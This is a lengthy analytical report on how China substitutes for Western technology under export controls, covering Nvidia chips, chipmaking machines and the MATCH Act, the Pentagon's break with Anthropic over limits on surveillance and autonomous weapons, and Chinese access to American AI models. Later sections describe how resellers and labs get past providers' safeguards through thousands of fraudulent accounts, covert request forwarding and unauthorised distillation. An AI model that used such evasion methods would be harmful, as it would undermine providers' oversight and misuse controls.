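Beijing has kept a stock of H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. If the reported count of 600,000 is right, admitting them would provide computing equal to about 60% of what Chinese firms are expected to be renting abroad at the end of 2026. Here, how much computing Chinese firms go without depends more on Beijing's policy than on Washington's.

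The other option is smuggling, and the American ban on Nvidia's H20 in 2025 offers a partial precedent. The Financial Times reported that traders sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in China in the three months after the ban. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the computing power that legal H20 sales had supplied in an average quarter. But Epoch also estimates that smugglers were already moving about 50,000 a quarter by late 2024, so the ban may not have increased smuggling. Smugglers will also find it harder to buy chips in Malaysia and Singapore in 2027 than they did in 2025.

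Chips already in China will soften the effect at first. A Chinese technology analyst told the state newspaper Global Times (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026) that existing H20s and H200s could sustain companies' current operations for six to twelve months, but that training the next generation of models would be harder. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to bring training home and run finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would fit the threshold, but developers would have to train on Chinese chips, which are worst at training, or use up the scarce Nvidia chips inside the country.

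The rule also has a drawback for Washington, because companies that can no longer rent chips abroad may turn to chips in China. The United States can press a Malaysian data centre to drop a customer, as it is doing now, but it has no such influence over the use of a chip in Shenzhen, whether smugglers or Huawei supplied it. Few renters can switch to Huawei chips while Chinese factories are at full capacity. But if SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, expands as planned, a company that loses its place in a Malaysian data centre in 2029 may be able to buy them instead.

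## Chipmaking machines: from American controls to joint controls

SMIC needs more machines to expand, and China still buys the best ones abroad. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, in which machines lay thin films on a silicon wafer, print patterns on them, etch away the unwanted parts and measure the result. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strong in films, etching and measurement. Tokyo Electron of Japan dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals.

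Printing, known as lithography, has the fewest suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The next best are immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. ASML sells most of those, and Japan's Nikon sells the rest.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could therefore close off nearly all the foreign supply. The missile agreement that limited drone sales could not do this, because China stayed outside it and exported drones. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines on its own in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023, so the same buyers faced restrictions first from one supplier country and then from three. The three countries acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country forum that normally coordinates controls on dual-use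 goods. Russia is a member and could have blocked the controls there, because the forum decides by consensus.

### When the United States acted alone

The October 2022 rules required licences to export American machines to advanced Chinese plants and barred Americans from helping those plants without a licence. They also expanded the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

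*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures what happened to trade after four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023. It uses monthly export records from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Taiwan. The records cover 17 customs categories for machines, 13 for chips and two for wafers. The paper leaves out measures against single firms such as Huawei.

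Like the China Rule study, this one uses difference-in-differences, but it compares sales of controlled products to China with both sales of the same products to other countries and sales of uncontrolled chip-industry products to China. Suppose Dutch sales of a controlled machine rose 50% in China and 10% elsewhere, while sales of uncontrolled machines grew at the same rate everywhere. The estimated effect of the controls would be the extra growth in China, about 36%.

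American chip exports to China fell 22% on the main estimate, which is only weakly significant, and 36% on one that looks only at trade that continued. Other countries' chip exports did not clearly change overall, and Taiwan's fell 26%. Its chipmakers work closely with American firms, so American rules reach them easily. For chips, then, other foreign sellers made up little of the loss, much as after the 2007 China Rule. Machines were different:

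| Exporter | Change in machine exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |
| All six non-American exporters | +66% |
| United States | no clear change |

The 66% rise is worth about $11.45 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues found no measurable fall in American machine exports for the other sellers to replace, so the rise is not clear evidence of rerouting. American firms may have kept their sales level but missed a boom that they would otherwise have shared, and they did lose market share in China while European firms gained it. Alternatively, most of the surge may have been extra buying that had little to do with lost American supply. In either case, these figures are not enough to calculate a replacement rate.

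The controls probably caused less than the full 66%. The estimate dropped to about 37% when the researchers allowed for wider swings in Chinese demand for related products. The Chinese state had been investing heavily in chip factories since well before 2022, and those factories needed machines with or without the controls. Sales of controlled and uncontrolled products had moved in parallel before the controls, which is reassuring but does not rule out a spending surge that began at about the same time as the controls.

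As in the other trade studies, the customs categories are broader than the controls, so much of the increase may be machines that anyone could still legally sell to China. American toolmakers also build machines in Singapore, so some of Singapore's 94% rise may be American products shipped from there instead of from the United States.

Stockpiling is the largest complication. The effect on machine sales was small at first and grew after about eight months. The October 2022 round was associated with a 28% increase, and the November 2023 round with a 74% increase. By November 2023, Chinese buyers knew that Japan and the Netherlands were tightening their own rules, so they had a strong reason to order early. China's total imports of chipmaking machines in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year before. Early purchases should reduce later sales, but the data end in August 2024, and earlier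 for Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Japan and the Netherlands join

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch rule took effect that September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines. EUV machines did not need a new rule, since ASML has never shipped one to China. ASML could still deliver most of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023 under licences it already had.

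ASML's sales to China rose steeply after the Dutch controls. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the company's annual reports. The later shares come from two press accounts, Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

| Year | China's share of ASML's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% (€2.9 billion) |
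| 2023 | 26% (€7.3 billion) |
| 2024 | 36% (€10.2 billion) |
| 2025 | nearly a third |
| 2026 | about a fifth |

The record year was therefore 2024, the first full year of joint controls. Chinese chipmakers could no longer freely buy the better immersion machines, so they bought the models below the threshold. ASML also had a long backlog of Chinese orders from years when other customers had taken most of its output. Tokyo Electron had a similar peak in the spring of 2024, when China provided nearly half its sales.

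ASML's sales to China have since fallen less than China's share of its revenue. Total revenue grew by about 15% in 2025, so China's share of nearly a third was still roughly €10 billion. In 2026, demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere has raised total revenue again, which lowers China's share even if Chinese customers spend the same. The controls, the end of stockpiling and China's move to domestic machines may each have contributed to the decline, but the company's totals don't show how much each did.

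The Dutch government has widened its rules twice. In September 2024 it extended licensing to two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i. Reuters reported that this matched limits the United States had imposed unilaterally the year before, and ASML expected no change to its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*. The change mainly moved licensing decisions from Washington to The Hague. In April 2025 the government added certain measuring and inspection machines.

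### Older machines, spare parts and servicing

Under the controls, China could still legally buy large numbers of less advanced DUV machines. A chipmaker can use an immersion DUV machine to print finer patterns than it was designed for by exposing the same layer several times. This takes more machine time and spoils more chips, but it lets a plant work without EUV. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips this way.

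Officials also had to trust buyers about where a machine would end up. The American rules depended largely on which plant the equipment was for, so a company could buy it for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to prevent this. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) also complains that Beijing uses front companies to get round rules that name particular firms.

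Servicing may matter more than either. Chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance and regular supplies of parts, and a plant that loses both will gradually make fewer good chips. American engineers had to stop helping advanced Chinese plants in October 2022, but the allies did not fully adopt the same restriction. Fortune (2024) reported that Washington sent a delegation to the Netherlands in April 2024 to press for an end to repairs on machines already in China. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, a consultancy's analysis, describes the difference as persisting despite heavy pressure from the Biden administration.

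A ban on repairs, unlike a ban on new sales, could undo some of the stockpiling of 2023 and 2024. It would work more slowly than cutting off spyware updates, because Chinese engineers can do some repairs themselves and take parts from spare machines.

### Chinese toolmakers

China's own toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching, cleaning and laying down thin films. The largest, Naura and AMEC, supply the country's main chipmakers. At the end of 2025, the press reported an unpublished rule requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese firms. If the reports are right, some of the recent fall in foreign toolmakers' sales to China was Beijing's choice, as with the Nvidia chips it has held back.

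Exports are a rough check on the quality of Chinese chipmaking machines, because foreign chipmakers can choose between them and the originals. Bonnet and colleagues found that China's exports of chipmaking equipment were still minimal in 2023. Buyers abroad may avoid an unfamiliar supplier for other reasons, such as a lack of local repair staff, so exports are better evidence of customers' trust in the machines than of the machines' technical limits.

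The gap is widest in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics, the best-known Chinese maker, built its commercial business on machines for a generation of chips that industry leaders reached around 2004. SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine in 2025. That December, the press reported that a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

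ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales further would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster, according to Stanciuc. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A new toolmaker improves by working with demanding customers, and before the controls those customers had little reason to accept a worse Chinese machine. But Beijing set up its main chip investment fund years before the controls and put about $20 billion into its first phase. The controls may have sped up an effort already under way, but least where the remaining problems are hardest. Buying ASML's machines while it learns to build its own would also give China more chips in the meantime.

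### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to close the remaining gaps by law. Lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. Nine Democrats and 19 Republicans have co-sponsored it, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

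The bill would ban exports of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China. It would also restrict Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by name. A committee removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine, Tom's Hardware reports. Every year for five years, officials would have to review which machines and plants are "chokepoints" that need controls.

Allies would get 150 days to match the American limits on selling and servicing the machines. After that, the Commerce Department would itself have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. It could do so through the foreign direct product rule, since ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines rely on American technology.

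The sponsors argue that current rules are stricter for American toolmakers than for their foreign competitors, and the trade figures support this. The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", because each country should set its own export rules. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told Dutch lawmakers in the spring that the Netherlands had raised its objections with members of Congress and the US government, according to the South China Morning Post. The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that he met the American commerce secretary in June. In December he made another, urgent trip to Washington, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress. The EU's trade commissioner has also criticised the bill.

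ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would also lose Chinese business.

In July lawmakers moved three export control measures on China into the annual defence bill, to which the MATCH Act is now tied. Support grew in the autumn with the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would tighten China's access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). But according to IO+, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the MATCH Act too broad and has said it may have to wait until 2027.

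### How much the joint controls closed

The controls have kept China from buying any EUV machines, and no other seller has appeared. Chinese chipmakers have had to work around the lack of these machines instead of finding a substitute, which has reduced speed and yield.

Controls on the better immersion machines took longer. About fifteen months passed between the American rules and the last deliveries under the old Dutch licences, and Chinese buyers used that time to stockpile machines. A lithography machine can run for decades, so those purchases will support production long after the sales stopped. If the three governments had acted on the same day, the stockpile would have been much smaller, though rumours of the talks might still have prompted some early buying.

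The diplomatic difficulties of the 2023 agreement were moderate. The agreement took months of American lobbying, and in July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need a licence from August. China also protested at each later extension. The MATCH Act has already caused more friction with the Dutch than those controls did, though Congress has not yet voted on it.

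No participant has left the arrangement in more than three years, but the United States has been less consistent about front companies. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklists to affiliates of the listed firms, then suspended the rule that November during a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

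A statute would make the machine controls much harder for a president to bargain away, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. It would also rely less on the allies' consent and more on compulsion. But Washington would still need help from Dutch and Japanese officials, who issue the licences and know the companies, to find out where the machines and spare parts go.

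## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The American military replaced Claude, an AI model it relied on, within months because rivals of similar quality were available, whereas Chinese chipmakers found no substitute for ASML's EUV machines. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, responded by excluding Anthropic as a supplier for any purpose.

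### What each side wanted

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit on use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits and kept two. Its terms already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

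Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic held that existing law was not written with AI in mind. The Pentagon can already collect information ranging from social media posts to concealed carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and AI makes it far easier to combine such records. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it wanted to.

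The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools, without conditions from a vendor. A spokesman said it had no interest in either of the disputed uses. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said there was a large grey area around both and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual cases with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block something. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the department called for permission in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's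 business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and allowed six months to move the work to another provider, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

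### Seven months to switch

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, had reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified systems days before the break. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own within hours (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). In May the department made deals with seven companies for classified networks.

Moving the work took much longer. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different model was simple. But each new model first had to pass security reviews, and staff had to rebuild the workflows around it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep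 checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Air Force Times reported that developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built on Claude to sift data, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement.

The war with Iran, which began just after the designation, made it harder to remove Claude quickly. In the war's first days the military relied heavily on Claude through Maven, according to Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Marine Corps moved sooner, telling Rozouvan and Barton that it would run Maven without Claude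 (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

A memorandum in early March gave the department 180 days, until around 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that the military used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran (吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both accounts could be true if some of that work ran outside Maven. The department has since confirmed that it stopped using Anthropic's products,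 according to a BBC report of 5 October relayed in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The halt came about five weeks after the department's deadline and a little over seven months after the break. It may not have covered the National Security Agency, a part of the department that reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

The replacement rate for the department's ordinary work was therefore probably close to 100% by October. The quality gap also looks small, although nobody has published a comparison on military tasks. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had led the break and had reason to praise the substitutes. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to GenAI.mil's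 inability to run agents or connect to an inbox, so the remark is weak evidence about the models themselves.

The department also never had to go without, because Claude kept working during the handover. Anthropic could not have switched it off, since the company has no access to a model once it is running on military systems. The Pentagon could choose when to stop using Claude, whereas Unit 8200 and NSO's customers depended on their suppliers from day to day.

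The Treasury, the health department and several other agencies cut off Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers and expected little disruption, because it did not depend on any single provider. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence.

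### Did the replacements carry the same limits?

OpenAI said its agreement protected the same two red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes part of the contract, so readers can compare the terms.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military use allowed, with limits set by the company | "all lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
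| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law (added days later) |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus filters that OpenAI runs on a cloud-only service |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it forbids only what law, regulation or department policy already forbids. Anthropic's clause ruled out lethal autonomous warfare altogether, while OpenAI's allows autonomous weapons where the rules don't require human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they exist today, so its models would stay bound by them even if the department later loosened its policy. As another safeguard, OpenAI does not put models on "edge devices" such as drones. That makes some weapons impractical, but a model in a data centre could still direct a drone over a radio link.

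OpenAI's terms are stronger on enforcement. Anthropic could neither see the military's requests to Claude nor block them, so its limits depended on the department honoring them. OpenAI says it can verify compliance independently and update its filters. It is uncertain how much these powers add, especially for surveillance. A request to match the names in two lists looks much the same whether the lists come from one investigation or from a sweep of millions of people.

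Critics questioned whether OpenAI's protections were real, and Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He later apologised for the memo, which also attacked OpenAI's conduct. The surveillance limit came only after OpenAI's staff and the public objected to the first version. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the "all lawful use" demand highly unusual.

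Less is known about the other suppliers' terms. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so xAI and the companies that signed in May presumably accepted that term. Some may have negotiated additions, as OpenAI did.

### Two courts, two answers

Federal law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Former defence officials, including a former CIA director, wrote to Congress that the power to designate such risks exists to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic had become hostile and might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

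The department had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, including the ban on contractors' civilian dealings with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic not to alter a model before delivering it.

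The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion during a war, and at a hearing in May two of the three judges appeared to accept that an unpredictable model from a distrusted vendor could be a risk (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the same two upheld the exclusion, finding that the department had "ample support" for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

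The exclusion therefore stands under one law, although a court has rejected it under another. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records no settlement.

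### Does one supplier's refusal change anything?

Hegseth made the case against refusing when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The military now has several other models, apparently all under the "all lawful uses" rule that Anthropic rejected, although OpenAI's contract adds some limits. Anthropic has lost whatever influence it had as a supplier, but accepting would not have preserved its two limits either, because the department required Anthropic to drop them. The fair comparison is between a Pentagon that can use Claude for any lawful purpose and one that can use Claude's rivals on similar terms, and on capability alone the two differ little.

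The weakest reply to this argument is that the refusal delayed the disputed uses. Removing Claude took seven months, but a replacement could take on new tasks as soon as it was cleared for classified networks. The refusal could have delayed the disputed uses by a few months at most, and nobody has shown that the department was planning either of them.

The effect on public debate is easier to see. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the break, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. This response gave other companies a commercial reason to take such limits seriously. By contrast, the three American firms that stepped back from police facial recognition in 2020 had little business at stake.

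OpenAI's amended contract is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal had an effect. OpenAI says it had wanted similar protections from the start, but it added the surveillance clause only after the backlash, which would have been unlikely if Anthropic had quietly signed. The gain is modest because the clause covers only one supplier and leaves room for interpretation.

The punishment may discourage other companies from refusing. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic makes the same point in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The dispute also gave the Pentagon a reason to buy from several suppliers. Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent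 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Any one of these suppliers could now withdraw without much disruption.

If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all also insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the department would have had to accept the limits, settle for a weaker model, or carry out Hegseth's threat to compel a company under the Defense Production Act.

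## American AI models blocked in China

The Pentagon could replace Claude with other American models, but developers in China don't have that choice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refuse to serve the country. Some have switched to Chinese models, and others buy the American ones from unauthorised resellers at a fraction of the official price. Chinese AI companies have also used access bought this way to train their own models, so some of the domestic substitutes get part of their quality from the American models they replace.

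### Three rounds of blocking

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but many Chinese start-ups built products on its models through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI enforced its regional limits lightly until June 2024, when it emailed these developers that it would take further measures to block them from 9 July. Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it did not support access from the regions it was blocking, but gave no reason for acting then. Microsoft's Azure cloud still offered OpenAI's models to business customers in China from data centres abroad, as Qian reported in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*.

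Anthropic already excluded users in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary in, for example, Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) then excluded any organisation more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also feared they would use Claude to build military applications or train competing models. It was the first large American AI company to announce a ban based on ownership, and the ban could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

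In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It describes these checks as part of its routine platform integrity, safety and compliance work. Signs that an account is reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country can trigger a check.

Beijing has also explicitly banned ChatGPT, and its internet filters make Claude and Gemini hard to reach. As with Nvidia's chips, some Chinese users would therefore have used domestic products anyway.

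### Free tokens for stranded developers

Chinese companies began trying to win over OpenAI's customers within days of the June 2024 emails. Baidu offered them 50 million free tokens (the chunks of text that models process), enough for roughly 37 million English words, plus more to match their previous use of OpenAI. Alibaba offered 22 million. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, offered 50 million for its best model and 100 million for a cheaper one, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. The promotions were short, and Baidu's ended on 25 July, 16 days after the cut-off, according to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024).

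Price was not an obstacle to switching, even without the promotions. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024, a month before OpenAI's warning, Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97% and Baidu made two lighter models free. The main question for developers was whether the Chinese models were good enough. Zhipu told them that its models fully matched OpenAI's range, but this was a marketing claim.

The Chinese models have since become much stronger. By February 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Leaderboard rankings may overstate their ability, because Chinese labs tend to put more effort into benchmarks.

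DeepSeek also spread so quickly within China in early 2025 that its app often turned users away with a "server busy" message. Users complained too that it refused harmless questions, including any that contained the abbreviation "CCP". Some kept paying for American models for these reasons. On Taobao, China's largest shopping site, one seller of access to Claude had made more than 50,000 sales by spring 2025, and many of the reviews came from computing students.

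### Resold access

Resellers forward Chinese customers' requests to American AI companies, making the requests appear to come from places those companies serve. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large and fairly open market whose customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. Prices are usually 70–90% below the official rate, and some sellers charge a tenth of it or less.

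Smuggled Nvidia chips, by contrast, cost up to twice the manufacturer's price. Smugglers have to buy the chips, whereas Claude resellers can get much of their supply for little or nothing by exploiting discounts and free credits or paying with stolen cards. Resellers may also earn money from records of their customers' conversations. Qian could not verify how common this is, but Anthropic later reported that SenseTime, the Chinese face-recognition developer, had bought such transcripts from data vendors.

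Banning accounts has not ended access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The identity checks did not stop large-scale access either. In a letter to American lawmakers reported by Lawfare, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, just after the checks began. Anthropic checks only selected users, so this does not show what universal checks would do.

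The block also makes it harder for Anthropic to watch for misuse. When a request comes through a reseller, Anthropic sees the reseller's account but not the user, so if it bans that account, the user may be able to continue through another.

### How much of the resold access is genuine

A customer cannot easily tell which model has answered. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The researchers, mostly at Germany's CISPA centre for information security, bought access to eight models from each of three resellers and compared the answers with those from the official services. A fingerprinting tool, which recognises a model by how it responds to set questions, identified a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases. The tool was right 96% of the time in trials on known models.

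In four of the 11 mismatches, the tool identified a newer or larger American model than the one on offer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Some of these may be errors, since a dishonest reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model. The other seven were clear downgrades. Two resellers' "GPT-5" resembled a small Chinese model, and another's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. The remaining four involved DeepSeek models, which people in China can use directly. Only three of the 18 tests of American models found a cheaper substitute.

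The audit also found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on a medical exam through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprints of all three resellers' services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Qian cites the result as an example of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open. A shared supplier or setting may explain it, since the three resellers agreed with the official answers at almost exactly the same rate, about 49.6%.

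Quality varied widely between resellers and models. On tests of mathematics and science, the best of the three resellers averaged less than 3 percentage points below the official services, and the worst almost 10 points below. The audit did not cover Claude, the model that Chinese developers seem to want most, and the three resellers may not be typical of the rest. The market is also unstable, since four of the 17 services have shut down.

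### What this does to the replacement rate

Suppose a block cuts Chinese developers off from 100 units of American model use. They replace 50 units with a Chinese model that does 80% of the job and 40 with resold access to American models, and go without the other 10. The raw replacement rate is 90%. Adjusted for quality, the rate is 80% if all the resold access is genuine, and 75% if a quarter of it comes from a model that does half the job. Resellers who substitute a weaker model therefore lower the average only modestly, but the buyer doesn't know which answers to distrust, and for medical or legal questions that may matter more than the average.

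Resold access could in principle replace more use than the block removed, because a developer who pays a tenth of the official price may use the model far more than before. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of today's traffic comes from Chinese customers, or how much those customers used the models before the blocks.

Mislabeled models make substitution even harder to count. When a reseller passes off Qwen as an American model, use of a Chinese substitute looks like continued access to American models. Conversely, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, and that DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests. The customers believed they had switched to a Chinese model.

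One of Moonshot's customers, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera records tracking a single person, and the request went to Claude. Anthropic had introduced its ownership rule partly to prevent military use of Claude, but this probable military user reached Claude without asking for it.

### Distillation and the dispute over its value

Moonshot and DeepSeek also kept Claude's answers as training material. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which American companies' terms forbid.

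In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a September report, it named more Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
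| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
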